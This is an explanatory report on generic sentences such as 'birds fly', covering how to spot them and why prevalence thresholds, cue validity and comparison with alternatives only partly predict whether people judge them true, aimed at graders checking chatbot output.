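# Generic claims such as "birds fly", and how to judge their truth in the output of language models

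## What a generic sentence is

A generic sentence, or generic, states a generalization about a kind of thing without specifying how many members of the kind it covers. Examples are "tigers are striped", "a duck lays eggs" and "birds fly". People use generics all the time and seldom misunderstand one another, but linguists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over what makes a generic true. The question now matters in practice because people have to check what chatbots write.

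Suppose a child asks a chatbot what makes birds different from other animals, and the answer includes "birds fly". A grader who marked this false because penguins and ostriches don't fly would be reading it as "all birds fly", and rejecting a sentence that almost every speaker of English accepts. Reading it as "some birds fly" is too weak, because some birds are flightless and yet people don't accept "birds are flightless". "Most birds fly" fits this example, but "most" doesn't fit "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which people also accept even though hardly any mosquitoes carry it.

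The grader needs the sentence's truth conditions, meaning what the world must be like for the sentence to be true. These are easy to state for a sentence with a quantifier, a word such as "all", "most" or "some" that indicates how many. Let p be the prevalence of a property, the share of a kind's members that have it. *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2016) gives the standard conditions as thresholds on p: "some dogs have four legs" is true if p > 0, and "most dogs have four legs" is true if p > 0.5. For "all", p has to equal 1. "Dogs have four legs" has no quantifier, and nobody has found a fixed threshold on p that gives its truth conditions.

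The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* credits the linguist Greg Carlson with a quick way to tell generics from quantified sentences. If someone asks how many ravens are black, "all ravens", "most ravens" and "some ravens" are possible replies, but "ravens are black" is not. Adverbs such as "usually" and "generally" behave more like quantifiers, and adding one can change whether a sentence seems true. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, while "books are usually paperbacks" is true.

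Researchers use "prevalence" both for the actual share of a kind that has a feature, which a person could in principle find by counting, and for what someone believes about the next member they will meet. Tessler and Goodman mean the second, and write it as P(f | k), the probability that a thing has feature f given that it belongs to kind k. The two can differ. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings that Ryu, Yang and Park had collected by asking people how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that a duck they encounter lays eggs. For sentences of this type, where only a minority of the kind has the property, the answers averaged 69.

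The wording of the question may partly explain this. In an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people gave similar estimates for how many ducks are female and how many lay eggs. But when told that Quacky is a duck, they agreed more readily that Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female. So asking about a single duck is a poor way to find out what share of ducks someone has in mind. Below, "prevalence" means the share of a kind that has a property, and "rated prevalence" means the answer people or models give when an experimenter asks about it.

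### Why language models write so many generics

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer people. The text used to train a language model is mostly human writing, and people use generics to generalize. Tessler and Goodman describe generics as ubiquitous in everyday conversation, present in every language, and especially common in what adults say to children. By about 30 months, children understand that a generic can be true despite exceptions.

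Generics also express much of what a model has to know to be useful. Pelletier (2009), in *Generics*, observes that much of our commonsense knowledge is generic, such as that potatoes contain vitamin C or that machines are made from metal. This is why researchers in artificial intelligence took an interest in generics long before chatbots. Few people who know these things could say what percentage of potatoes or machines they apply to, and few texts give a figure. Abassy and colleagues give the frequency of generics in text as their reason for studying language models, since a model is not explicitly taught when a generic is true and has to learn what it can from examples.

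People also ask chatbots about kinds, such as what snakes eat or whether a medicine causes drowsiness, and the natural short answer to such a question is a generic.

### The forms a generic takes in English

The most common form of generic sentence uses a bare plural, a plural noun with no article or quantifier, as in "ducks lay eggs". English has at least three other forms. The indefinite singular uses "a" or "an" ("a duck lays eggs"), and the definite singular uses "the" ("the tiger is striped"). The third uses a mass noun, which names something we do not ordinarily count, as in "gold is a metal" or "nicotine is highly addictive".

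These forms are not freely interchangeable, which matters when someone rewrites a model's sentence before checking it. "A madrigal is polyphonic" sounds fine, but "a madrigal is popular" sounds odd, even though "madrigals are popular" is good English (and perhaps false). The linguist John Lawler explained in 1973 that the indefinite singular suits only properties that seem necessary or inherent to the kind. In a pair of examples from Pelletier, changing the form also changes whether the claim is true. He counts "Italians are good skiers" as true because a few Italians ski very well by international standards, but he counts "an Italian is a good skier" as false because it suggests that a typical or randomly chosen Italian will probably ski well.

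The definite singular has its own restriction, since the noun apparently has to name a well-established kind. "The Coke bottle has a narrow neck" works as a statement about Coke bottles in general, but a listener would take "the green bottle has a narrow neck" to be about a particular bottle. Background knowledge can establish a kind. If everybody knew that green glass kept certain life-saving antibiotics effective, "the green bottle saves lives" could be a true generic.

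No grammatical form is used only for generics. "Tigers are on the front lawn" and "tigers are striped" both have a bare plural as their subject, but the first is about some particular tigers. Few languages, if any, have a spoken word that marks a sentence as generic in the way that "all" marks a universal claim, though many semanticists posit a silent one, called Gen, in the sentence's underlying logical form.

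Some writers also apply the term "generic" to habitual sentences such as "Mary smokes after work", which generalize over occasions in one person's life. These sentences raise some of the same puzzles, but they make no claim about a kind, so this report does not count them as generics.

### Claims about members and claims about the kind

"Tigers are striped" and "dodos are extinct" look alike, and a grader has to check them in quite different ways. Linguists call the first a characterizing generic. It generalizes over individual tigers, and whatever exactly makes it true, the stripes on individual tigers have something to do with it. "Dodos are extinct" is a direct kind predication: it attributes a property to the kind itself. No single dodo was ever extinct, because only a kind can be. "Tigers are widespread" and "the domestic cat is common" work in the same way. (Older papers call characterizing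 generics I-generics and direct kind predications D-generics, for "indefinite" and "definite".)

The indefinite singular helps tell them apart. Leslie's *Generics* notes that "a tiger is striped" is acceptable while "a dinosaur is extinct" is not, at least on the ordinary reading. Asking whether the property could apply to one member gives the same result, since a single tiger can have stripes but cannot be widespread.

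Direct kind predications give a fact-checker comparatively little trouble. "Dodos are extinct" is true if the species has died out, and no share of dodos comes into it. Pelletier lists several other sentences about kinds in which counting the members that have the property would be a mistake:

- "Man set foot on the Moon in 1969" is true because of what one man did.
- "The German consumer bought 11,000 BMWs last year" reports a total.
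- "The American family contains 2.1 children" reports an average, and no family has 2.1 children.

A chatbot's paragraph on a country or an animal may well mix sentences like these with characterizing generics. A grader who asks what share of families the last example applies to has misread it.

The philosopher David Liebesman argues that characterizing generics are themselves direct kind predications, so that "tigers have stripes" attributes having stripes to the kind. The standard objection comes from sentences such as "cats lick themselves", which usually means that each cat licks its own body. A formula on which the kind licks the kind does not capture that meaning. Whoever is right about the logical form, the two types of sentence still differ in how we can check them. We can look up whether dodos are extinct in an encyclopedia, but counting striped tigers does not obviously settle whether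 tigers are striped. From here on, "generic" means a characterizing generic.

### Seven test sentences

The literature returns again and again to a small stock of examples. Seven of them are enough to test most proposals about truth conditions.

| Sentence | Accepted verdict | Approximate prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs are mammals | True | All dogs |
| Birds fly | True | Most birds |
| Ducks lay eggs | True | Under half: mature females only |
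| Ducks are female | False | About half |
| Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | True | Under 1% |
| Books are paperbacks | False | Over 80% |
| Humans are right-handed | False | Roughly 90% |

No cut-off applied to the last column reproduces the verdicts in the middle one. These verdicts began as the intuitions of philosophers and linguists, and other people's judgments have matched them reasonably well. In work by Prasada and colleagues that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, people tended to reject "books are paperbacks" while judging that most books are paperbacks. People also tend to reject "Canadians are right-handed", which is similar to the last sentence in the table. At least one prominent philosopher, Rachel Sterken, disputes the verdict on the mosquito sentence and holds that people who accept generics of this sort are mistaken. "Accepted verdict" therefore means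 the judgment of most speakers and most theorists, which is strong evidence about whether a sentence is true, though speakers can be wrong.

The prevalence figures vary in quality. The two duck sentences need hardly any measurement. Only female ducks lay eggs, so laying eggs cannot be more common among ducks than being female, yet speakers accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female". The proportion of birds that fly depends a little on whether one counts species or individuals, and on how one treats farmed chickens, but it is a majority either way.

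Leslie writes, in a shorter encyclopedia entry also called *Generics*, that fewer than one percent of mosquitoes carry West Nile virus. Surveillance data suggest that the true figure is well below that. *Evolutionary dynamics and molecular epidemiology of West Nile virus in New York* reports a mean prevalence of 0.28% among mosquitoes tested in New York State between 1999 and 2015. That figure covers only *Culex pipiens* and *Culex restuans*, two species in which the virus circulates.

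A count across many species comes out lower. *Patterns of mosquito and arbovirus community composition and ecological indexes* covers 3,100,263 mosquitoes trapped in the northeastern United States between 2001 and 2018. The laboratory tested them in 213,101 batches and found a mosquito-borne virus in 3,640, with West Nile virus making up 58.7% of the positives. About 2,140 batches therefore contained West Nile virus, so at least about 0.07% of the mosquitoes carried it. The true share may be higher, since a positive batch can hold several infected mosquitoes. Half of the species tested never yielded the virus, which probably accounts for much of the gap between the two surveys. A grader looking for a single prevalence figure would first have to decide which mosquitoes the sentence is about, because the sentence doesn't specify.

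Leslie's figure for paperbacks, over eighty percent, is best read as a round number. It presumably depends on whether one counts titles, copies sold or copies on shelves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the share of right-handed humans at over ninety percent, which is a fair summary, though estimates vary. *Transmission of human handedness*, a 2026 reanalysis of family data, draws on 17 studies published between 1913 and 1985, in which the share of left-handers ranges from 3.56% to 24.57%. If everyone else counts as right-handed, the share of right-handers ranges from about 75% to 96%. All 17 studies recorded which hand people prefer, not which performs better, and 16 sampled only American and British populations. Speakers who reject "humans are right-handed" would hardly change their minds on learning that the share was 96% rather than 75%, so the variation doesn't affect their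 verdict on the sentence.

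## Finding the generic claims in a text

Graders can easily miss generic claims because there is no special word to search for. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) points out that searching for bare plurals misses some generics and picks up sentences that aren't generic. The search misses "a goldfish has bad memory", for example, but finds "mosquitoes are torturing me", which is about the particular mosquitoes in the room.

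Bare plurals about particular things are common in writing. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025), in *MGEN*, collected sentences with bare plural subjects and present-tense verbs from web pages and academic papers. They included "Svp binding sites are underlined", which describes a figure, and "tickets cost £12", which describes one event. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) accepted only 3.2 million of 14.3 million such sentences, or 22%, as generic. It also rejected garbled sentences and ones it scored as doubtful, so the true share of generics was probably higher.

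### Three tests and where they mislead

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to tell a generic from a claim about particular things. One is to replace the noun with a more general one and check whether the sentence is still true. "Tigers are on the front lawn" is about particular tigers, and if it is true, then "animals are on the front lawn" is also true. We can tell that "tigers are striped" is not about particular tigers because it is true but "animals are striped" is false.

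A sentence that stays true when a broader term replaces its subject could be a generic or a claim about particular individuals. "Robins lay eggs" is a generic, yet "birds lay eggs" is also true. A grader who relied on that one replacement would wrongly group "robins lay eggs" with "tigers are on the lawn", which is about particular tigers.

Another test is to insert "usually" and see how much the meaning changes. "Tigers are usually striped" means nearly the same as "tigers are striped", but adding "usually" to "tigers are on the front lawn" turns a report about particular tigers into a strange claim about where tigers spend their time. The test gives the wrong result for generics that are true of only a few members of a kind. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is a generic, but "mosquitoes usually carry malaria" is false. The encyclopedia suggests "sometimes" for sentences like this. A grader can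 try both words and count the sentence as generic if either roughly preserves its meaning.

A grader can also ask whether the predicate names a lasting property or a passing state, a distinction Greg Carlson drew in 1977. An individual-level predicate, such as "is tall", "knows French" or "is a mammal", names a property that a thing normally has for a long time, often for its whole existence. A stage-level predicate, such as "is drunk", "is barking" or "is on the lawn", names a state that normally passes. When the subject is a bare plural, the predicate usually determines whether the sentence is generic. "Students know French" is generic, while "students are speaking French" is about some particular students. Grammar can help when the meaning is unclear. "John saw Bill drunk" is good English and "John saw Bill intelligent" is not, so "drunk" is stage-level and "intelligent" is individual-level.

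The predicate is a poorer guide to whether a claim is generic when the subject is singular. Someone who says "the tiger is intelligent" in front of a cage is talking about the tiger in the cage, even though intelligence is a lasting property. The linguist Yael Greenberg found a similar problem with "a". "Famous semanticists sing German arias in the shower" is a generic, but "a famous semanticist sings German arias in the shower" sounds like a statement about one person. The predicate can also mislead when the subject is a bare plural. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues told their annotators not to count "arrows indicate acceleration" as generic because it makes sense only beside a particular diagram, even though the predicate describes a lasting property of the arrows.

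Even when a sentence is clearly generic, it may be unclear what it generalizes about. Carlson's example is "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific". It can mean that typhoons in general come from there, or that the area is one where typhoons form. If many typhoons formed elsewhere, that would count against the first reading but not the second. Inserting "usually" after "typhoons" brings out only the first reading, which is the less natural reading of the original sentence.

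### Context, habits and long sentences

Sometimes you need the surrounding text to tell whether a sentence is generic. Friedrich and Pinkal (2015), in *Discourse-sensitive Automatic Identification of Generic Expressions*, give the example "the recent year's growth twigs are green and turn dark brown". On its own, this could come from a story about one tree. In the text, it follows a sentence about how sugar maples color in the fall, so it refers to the new twigs of any sugar maple in any year.

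Habitual sentences such as "Mary smokes after work" are easy to confuse with generics because they also pass the "usually" test. *Decomposing Generalization* (Govindarajan, Van Durme and White, 2019) sets out the standard three-way division. "Mary ate oatmeal for breakfast today" is episodic because it reports a particular event, "Mary eats oatmeal for breakfast" is habitual, and "bishops move diagonally" is generic. To tell habituals from generics, a grader has to check whether the subject is an individual, like Mary, or a kind, like bishops.

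A sentence can also be generic and habitual at once. Friedrich and Pinkal contrast "John smokes after dinner" with "gentlemen smoke after dinner", which generalizes over both gentlemen and dinners. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such readings "doubly generic" and gives "birds fly" as an example. Such sentences allow two kinds of exception. One gentleman may never smoke, and another may smoke after most dinners but not all.

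Most examples of generics in the philosophical literature have fewer than five words. The generics that Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues collected average 16.65 words, and a sentence of that length often contains several claims. One sentence in their collection implies that soybeans contain an inhibitor of trypsin, that trypsin is important for digestion, and that cooking can destroy the inhibitor. A grader would have to check each claim separately.

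A sentence can also mix generic and particular claims, so it is better to label clauses than whole sentences. In *Annotating genericity*, Friedrich, Palmer and colleagues (2015) split "blobfish look funny and were voted the most ugly animal" into two clauses. The first describes what blobfish are like in general, while the second has the same subject but reports a single vote.

Generics inside "that" clauses are harder still. In "she maintains that the belief that technology improves education is widely accepted", the generic is "technology improves education", and the speaker has not endorsed it. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues left such cases out to keep their search manageable. Someone grading a chatbot can't leave them out, because "research shows that" is a common way to introduce and endorse a generic.

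### How well human annotators agree

Researchers measure how hard generics are to identify by having several annotators label the same text. The usual measure of agreement is kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

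Friedrich and colleagues calculated κ for ACE-2005, a large collection of news, web and telephone text in which annotators had marked noun phrases as specific, generic, underspecified or negated. For grammatical subjects, two annotators agreed 79% of the time, against 58% expected by chance, so κ was 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.50. The label "underspecified" caused much of the disagreement. Both annotators marked 597 subjects as generic, but for another 652, one annotator chose "generic" and the other "underspecified". Friedrich and colleagues blame the guidelines, which used "underspecified" both for truly ambiguous phrases and for people whose identity was hard to establish, as in "officials reported".

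They then wrote their own guidelines, with two questions: whether the subject refers to a kind, and whether the clause describes what that kind or its members are like. These are their results for the second question.

| Type of text | Share of clauses labeled generic | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 50.1% | 0.72 |
| Jokes | 11.6% | 0.63 |
| Fiction | 2.5% | 0.59 |
| Essays | 27.9% | 0.56 |
| News | 3.4% | 0.33 |
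| Blogs | 10.4% | 0.13 |

Scores from different texts are only roughly comparable, because a high κ is harder to reach when one label is rare. Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences in agreement, though, since generics are even rarer in fiction than in news, and the annotators agreed much better on fiction. The blogs were full of "you" and "one", which can mean the reader or people in general, and one annotator hardly ever labeled clauses with these words as generic. Chatbots often use "you" when they give advice, so agreement may well be lower on their advice than on their explanations.

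Within Wikipedia, κ ranged from 0.78 for medicine to 0.60 for ethnic groups and organized crime. In articles on ethnic groups, the annotators often could not tell whether a name such as "the Bari" referred to a kind of person or to one very large group of particular people.

Habituals are harder to identify than generics, even for trained annotators. For one collection of labeled clauses, Govindarajan and colleagues cite inter-annotator agreement (κ) of 0.68 for generic clauses and 0.43 for habitual ones.

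Percent agreement can overstate how reliably annotators identify generics. When two annotators checked 300 sentences from MGEN, they agreed on 82% of them. But 87% of their labels were "generic", and two people who chose labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 77% of the time. κ, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only about 0.22.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the sentences themselves. In *Specifying Genericity through Inclusiveness and Abstractness Continuous Scales* (Collacciani, Ravelli and Bolognesi, 2024), untrained people rated the nouns in 324 sentences by moving a slider between "a particular X" and "all X". One person's ratings had a reliability of only 0.52, where 1 is perfect, but the average of 30 people's ratings had a reliability of 0.97. The averages also showed that some expert labels were arbitrary. Experts had labeled "Many countries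 abolished the monarchy in the 20th century" non-generic and a sentence about the rights that Asian countries have tended to favor generic, but the two scored 0.57 and 0.59.

It therefore makes sense to have several people label a doubtful clause and say how sure they are. Govindarajan and colleagues had annotators judge whether a noun referred to a kind. Using a model, they estimated agreement between two annotators (κ) at 0.51 when both were fully confident and 0.12 when at least one had no confidence.

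### How well programs find generics

Friedrich and Pinkal trained a program to label the clauses of Wikipedia articles as generic or not. It was right 77.4% of the time when it judged each clause separately, and 80.7% when it also considered the labels of neighboring clauses. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the program used only features of the subject, such as whether it was a bare plural, and was 78.8% when it used only features of the rest of the clause, such as the tense of the verb. The form of the subject, which a search for bare plurals relies on, was therefore less useful than the rest of the clause.

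Later programs used pretrained language models. *Discriminative and Generative Transformer-based Models For Situation Entity Classification* (Rezaee, Darvish and colleagues, 2021) combined two, BERT and GPT-2, to sort clauses into seven types, including generic and habitual. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, was 79.1 out of 100. On kinds of text absent from its training data, it scored 62.7 for technical writing (human annotators scored 54.7) and 73.1 for news (humans scored 78.6). These scores cover all seven clause types, so they are only a rough guide to how well the program finds generics.

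The MGEN classifier has a much higher F1, over 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its test was easier. Generics from an earlier collection, ConGen, made up 79% of the test sentences, so a program that called every sentence generic would have had an F1 of 0.88. GPT-4 wrote the non-generic sentences. The human check of 300 sentences is better evidence that most sentences the classifier accepts are generic, but it doesn't measure how many generics the classifier missed.

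In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (September 2026), Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues applied automatic labels to 527 million Reddit posts about social groups. The labels record, clause by clause, how far each post generalizes beyond particular people and events. The team built its own labeling models because no widely accessible ones existed. They also found that three sentiment-detection programs, run on the same posts, marked between 20% and 64% of them as negative, which shows the risk of relying on a single program.

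BERT and GPT-2 are small by 2026 standards, and a current model may well do better. Any improvement would be hard to measure on blogs or news, because human annotators agree so poorly on the labels for those texts.

### A worked example

The first column of this table, read from top to bottom, is an invented chatbot reply to someone who sent two photos of foxes in the garden and asked whether the foxes were a problem.

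| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes eat worms, fruit and kitchen scraps. | Generic | "Usually" would hardly change the meaning |
| Most foxes keep away from people. | Quantified | "Most" indicates how many |
| Cubs are playing on the lawn in your second photo. | Particular | Playing is a passing state, and "animals are playing on the lawn" would be true too |
| The fox by the shed has mange and sleeps there during the day. | Particular | Both halves are about one fox, and the second is habitual |
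| Mange spreads to dogs. | Generic | The subject is a mass noun, and the claim is about mange in general |
| Your neighbor is right that foxes dig up lawns. | Particular, containing a generic | The main clause is about the neighbor |
| The vixen gives birth in spring. | Probably generic | It follows a remark about foxes in general |

The sentence about the neighbor needs two labels. The chatbot endorsed the generic "foxes dig up lawns" by writing "is right that", so a grader should check that generic. If the reply had said "your neighbor thinks that foxes dig up lawns", the chatbot would only have reported the neighbor's opinion.

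The meaning of the last sentence depends on its position. If it came straight after the sentence about the fox by the shed, "the vixen" would probably mean that fox. A grader who isn't sure should record the doubt, because the reading determines whether to look for evidence about foxes in general or about a single animal.

The reply contains four generic claims. A search for sentences that begin with a bare plural would find only one of them, the claim about what foxes eat. It would also return the sentence about the cubs, which is not generic.

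## Why a percentage does not settle whether a generic is true

Suppose a grader finds "ducks lay eggs" in a chatbot's answer and looks up the share of ducks that do. The grader still needs a rule to turn that share into a verdict. The obvious rules come from quantifiers. A generic could be marked true if all members of the kind have the property, if most do, or if some do. Three graders, each using a different one of these rules, would mark the seven test sentences as follows.

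| Sentence | Accepted verdict | "All" grader | "Most" grader | "Some" grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs are mammals | True | True | True | True |
| Birds fly | True | False (wrong) | True | True |
| Ducks lay eggs | True | False (wrong) | False (wrong) | True |
| Ducks are female | False | False | False | True (wrong) |
| Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | True | False (wrong) | False (wrong) | True |
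| Books are paperbacks | False | False | True (wrong) | True (wrong) |
| Humans are right-handed | False | False | True (wrong) | True (wrong) |

The "all" grader makes three mistakes, each time by rejecting a true sentence. The "some" grader also makes three, but only because it marks all seven sentences true and four of them happen to be. The "most" grader does worst, with four mistakes, and would make a fifth if slightly more than half of all ducks turned out to be female. Theorists picked these sentences because they are difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often each rule would fail on an ordinary paragraph about birds, where "most" may well do better.

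Moving the cut-off can't fix the problem, because the grader will mark at least two of the seven sentences wrongly whatever number they pick. If the cut-off is low enough to accept "ducks lay eggs", the grader must also accept three false sentences, since more ducks are female than lay eggs, and the percentages for paperbacks and right-handers are higher still. With a cut-off too high for "ducks lay eggs", the grader rejects both that sentence and the one about mosquitoes, which is also true.

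Another problem is vagueness, because no exact percentage seems to mark where a generic stops being true. Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, adapt the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. "Cats like milk" is true if 100% of cats like milk, and lowering the figure by one percentage point never seems to make the sentence false. But 99 such drops lead to the absurd result that the sentence is true if 1% of cats like milk. A grader could avoid a cutoff by scoring generics on a scale instead of marking them true or false. But if the score depended only on prevalence, "people are right-handed" would score higher than "ducks lay eggs", even though people find the duck sentence more acceptable.

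Adding "usually" to a generic and grading the new sentence doesn't help either. The word is useful for spotting generics, but using it to judge their truth repeats the errors of the "most" grader. "Humans are usually right-handed" is true although the generic "humans are right-handed" is false, and "mosquitoes usually carry the West Nile virus" is false although the generic is true. Adding "sometimes" gives the right result for mosquitoes, but "ducks are sometimes female" is also true, while "ducks are female" is false. Choosing the right word for each sentence would require already knowing whether the generic is true.

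### Characteristic and merely common properties

Nearly all humans are over three years old, yet people tend to reject "humans are over three years old". According to a summary by Abassy and colleagues, the psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues proposed in 2013 that people accept a generic when the property is characteristic of the kind and not merely common among its members. Laying eggs is characteristic of ducks in this sense. A baby is as human as anyone else, so being over three is not characteristic of humans.

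Prasada and colleagues sorted their generics into seven types, including properties that are part of what the kind is ("ducks lay eggs"), properties that are merely common ("cars have radios"), and striking properties ("mosquitoes carry malaria"). People generally accept 60 of the 84 sentences in the full set, but not the other 24.

People accept "cars have radios", so a property doesn't have to be characteristic of a kind for people to accept the generic. Ryu and colleagues asked new participants to rate the same 84 sentences from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). "Cars have radios" averaged 2.41, while "humans are over 3 years old" averaged −0.67. Whether a property is characteristic can explain why people accept a generic despite many exceptions, but it doesn't explain why they accept some generics about merely common properties and reject others.

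In the same ratings, "US presidents are over 35" averaged 2.38, although it is also a claim about a minimum age. One possible reason for the difference is that the US Constitution sets an age requirement for presidents. But participants also thought that a president was far more likely to be over 35 than a human was to be over 3 (95 against 62 on a scale from 0 to 100), so prevalence could explain some of the gap.

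Graders who rely on whether a property is characteristic of a group have to avoid circular reasoning. If their only reason for calling right-handedness uncharacteristic of Canadians is that "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false, they are still judging the claim by how it sounds. It is more informative to ask why members of the group have the property. Ducks lay eggs because of how ducks reproduce, but nothing about being Canadian makes anyone right-handed.

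### Weak evidence, strong conclusions

In 2010, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman ran experiments with invented animals, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. In one task, participants learned what percentage of a kind had some property and judged whether the generic was true. In the other, they read the generic and estimated the percentage. Participants who read a generic such as "lorches have purple feathers", an example given by Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015), estimated that nearly all lorches had purple feathers. But participants judged such sentences true at much lower percentages. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) reports that they did so even when as few as 10% of the animals had the property.

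A reader can therefore judge a generic true and still be misled by it. Brandone and colleagues use the example "parrots carry psittacosis" (an infection people can catch from birds). Someone who hears it could reasonably conclude that all or most parrots are infected. "Ducks lay eggs" is unlikely to mislead people this way, because they already know that drakes don't lay. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and then they can't correct the estimate themselves. A grader who has marked such a sentence true still has to consider what a reader will conclude from it.

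### Cue validity

Lions have manes, and people readily say so, but they hesitate over "lions are male". Yet more lions are male than have manes, since only mature males have them. The difference is that a mane identifies an animal as a lion, which being male does not. Psychologists use the term cue validity for how strongly having a property indicates that a thing belongs to the kind. Cue validity is P(k | f), the probability of the kind given the feature, whereas prevalence is P(f | k). Cue validity can be high even when prevalence is low. For example, hardly any mosquitoes carry malaria, but an insect that carries malaria is almost certainly a mosquito.

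Ryu and colleagues measured how prevalence and cue validity combine. They asked 360 people in the United States to rate how acceptable the sentences were. Each person rated seven, giving about 30 ratings per sentence. Another 96 people each rated either prevalence or cue validity for 42 sentences. For "ducks lay eggs", people rating prevalence judged how likely a duck they met would be to lay eggs, from 0 to 100. People rating cue validity judged how likely an egg-laying bird was to be a duck, from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely).

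The word "bird" in the cue-validity question matters because cue validity depends on what else might have the property. A toy in a dress is probably a doll, whereas a thing in a dress could also be a schoolgirl or a princess. Ryu and colleagues therefore asked the first group which broader category they had in mind when they judged each sentence, and used the most common answer. They got a cue validity of 2.00 for the sentence about dolls in dresses, compared with the 0.47 that Prasada and colleagues had got without specifying a category.

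Twenty of the sentences place one kind inside another, as in "dogs are mammals". The acceptability of these sentences depended mainly on prevalence, with a correlation of 0.87 between rated prevalence and acceptability. Sentences with high cue validity tended to be less acceptable, because cue validity is high for backward sentences such as "mammals are hamsters", since an animal that is a hamster is certain to be a mammal.

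The other 64 sentences attribute a feature to a kind. Ryu and colleagues fitted this equation to them:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is the predicted acceptability, P is rated prevalence and C is rated cue validity. A positive A means that people lean toward accepting the sentence. Some illustrative inputs show how it behaves:

- A rare but distinctive property, with P = 10 and C = 2.5, gives −1.81 + 0.40 + 2.90 − 0.25 = 1.24, so people should accept the generic.
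- A property that half the kind has and that points away from the kind, with P = 50 and C = −1, gives −1.81 + 2.00 − 1.16 + 0.50 = −0.47, so they should reject it.
- A very common property that indicates nothing either way, with P = 90 and C = 0, gives −1.81 + 3.60 = 1.79, so they should accept it.

The last set of inputs roughly fits "Canadians are right-handed", which people reject.

The final term, −0.01PC, makes each factor matter less as the other rises. At C = 0, ten extra points of prevalence add 0.4 to acceptability, while at C = 2.5 they add only 0.15. Setting A to zero gives the prevalence a generic needs, which falls from about 59 when C is −1 to about 45 when C is 0 and about 22 when C is 1. Above a C of about 1.6, any prevalence is enough. That can't be right, because a generic would pass even if no member had the property. But no feature sentence in the study had a rated prevalence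 below 21, so the equation is a guess below that point.

Putting the participants' own average ratings into the equation gives a better idea of where it works.

| Sentence | P | C | Equation | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 23.61 | 2.26 | 1.22 | 2.26 |
| Lions have manes | 60.04 | 2.23 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Lions are male | 68.17 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| Ducks lay eggs | 70.00 | 0.54 | 1.24 | 2.76 |
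| Ducks are female | 52.45 | −0.91 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Canadians are right-handed | 72.22 | −0.29 | 0.95 | −0.87 |
| Engineers are male | 69.32 | 0.38 | 1.14 | −1.29 |

Ryu and colleagues published the coefficients to two decimal places, and the rounding alone could shift most of these results by about half a point (nearly a full point for the manes). That is too small to explain the equation's poor predictions in the last two rows. Abassy and colleagues, who refitted the equation before testing whether language models follow it, report that prevalence and cue validity explain 55% of the variance in people's ratings of the feature sentences, which is a good result for two variables but leaves nearly half the variance unexplained.

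All 30 feature sentences with a cue validity of at least 1.3 had positive ratings, even when prevalence was low. Prevalence failed most clearly as a guide for four sentences that people rejected even though rated prevalence was above 60: the two at the bottom of the table, "teachers are female" and "humans are over 3 years old". All four are about people, and Ryu and colleagues suggest that we know so much about people that counterexamples come to mind easily, or that we don't like to endorse stereotypes. Reluctance to stereotype is plausible for engineers and teachers but hardly for right-handed Canadians. People also accepted "preschoolers cannot vote" and "bachelors are unmarried", so being about humans can't be the whole explanation. Whether the property is characteristic of the group seems to explain these cases better.

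In the duck row, P is the prevalence people estimated, not the real share of ducks that lay eggs. Ryu and colleagues chose rated prevalence because they think experience shapes people's judgments more than facts about populations do. For example, most pictures of lions show a mane. But a grader who looked up the real share of ducks and entered, say, 40 would get an acceptability of 0.20, and 30 would give −0.15. The equation clearly predicts acceptance only with the inflated figure of 70, and people may give that figure partly because they already accept that ducks lay eggs. The equation describes how people's judgments relate to each other, and is poorly suited to grading from measured percentages.

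Some of the textbook verdicts look less firm in these data. "Books are paperbacks", which theorists treat as plainly false, averaged 0.97, on the accepting side of the scale. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) also reports that the people surveyed endorsed some standard examples from the literature less than expected. The seven textbook verdicts are useful for ruling out bad rules, but a grader shouldn't expect every reader to agree with all of them.

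### Comparison with other kinds, and danger

A simpler explanation for the Canadians is that they are no more right-handed than anyone else. Kochari, van Rooij and Schulz (2020), in *Generics and Alternatives*, turn this idea into a formula, in which how acceptable a generic is equals the prevalence of the property in the kind minus its prevalence in the alternatives:

P(f | G) − P(f | alternatives to G)

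If about 90% of Canadians and about 90% of other people are right-handed, the result is zero, so there is no reason to say that Canadians are right-handed. The formula works less well for the mosquito sentence. With the New York survey's figure of 0.28% and no infection in other insects, it gives only 0.0028, even though people readily accept the sentence.

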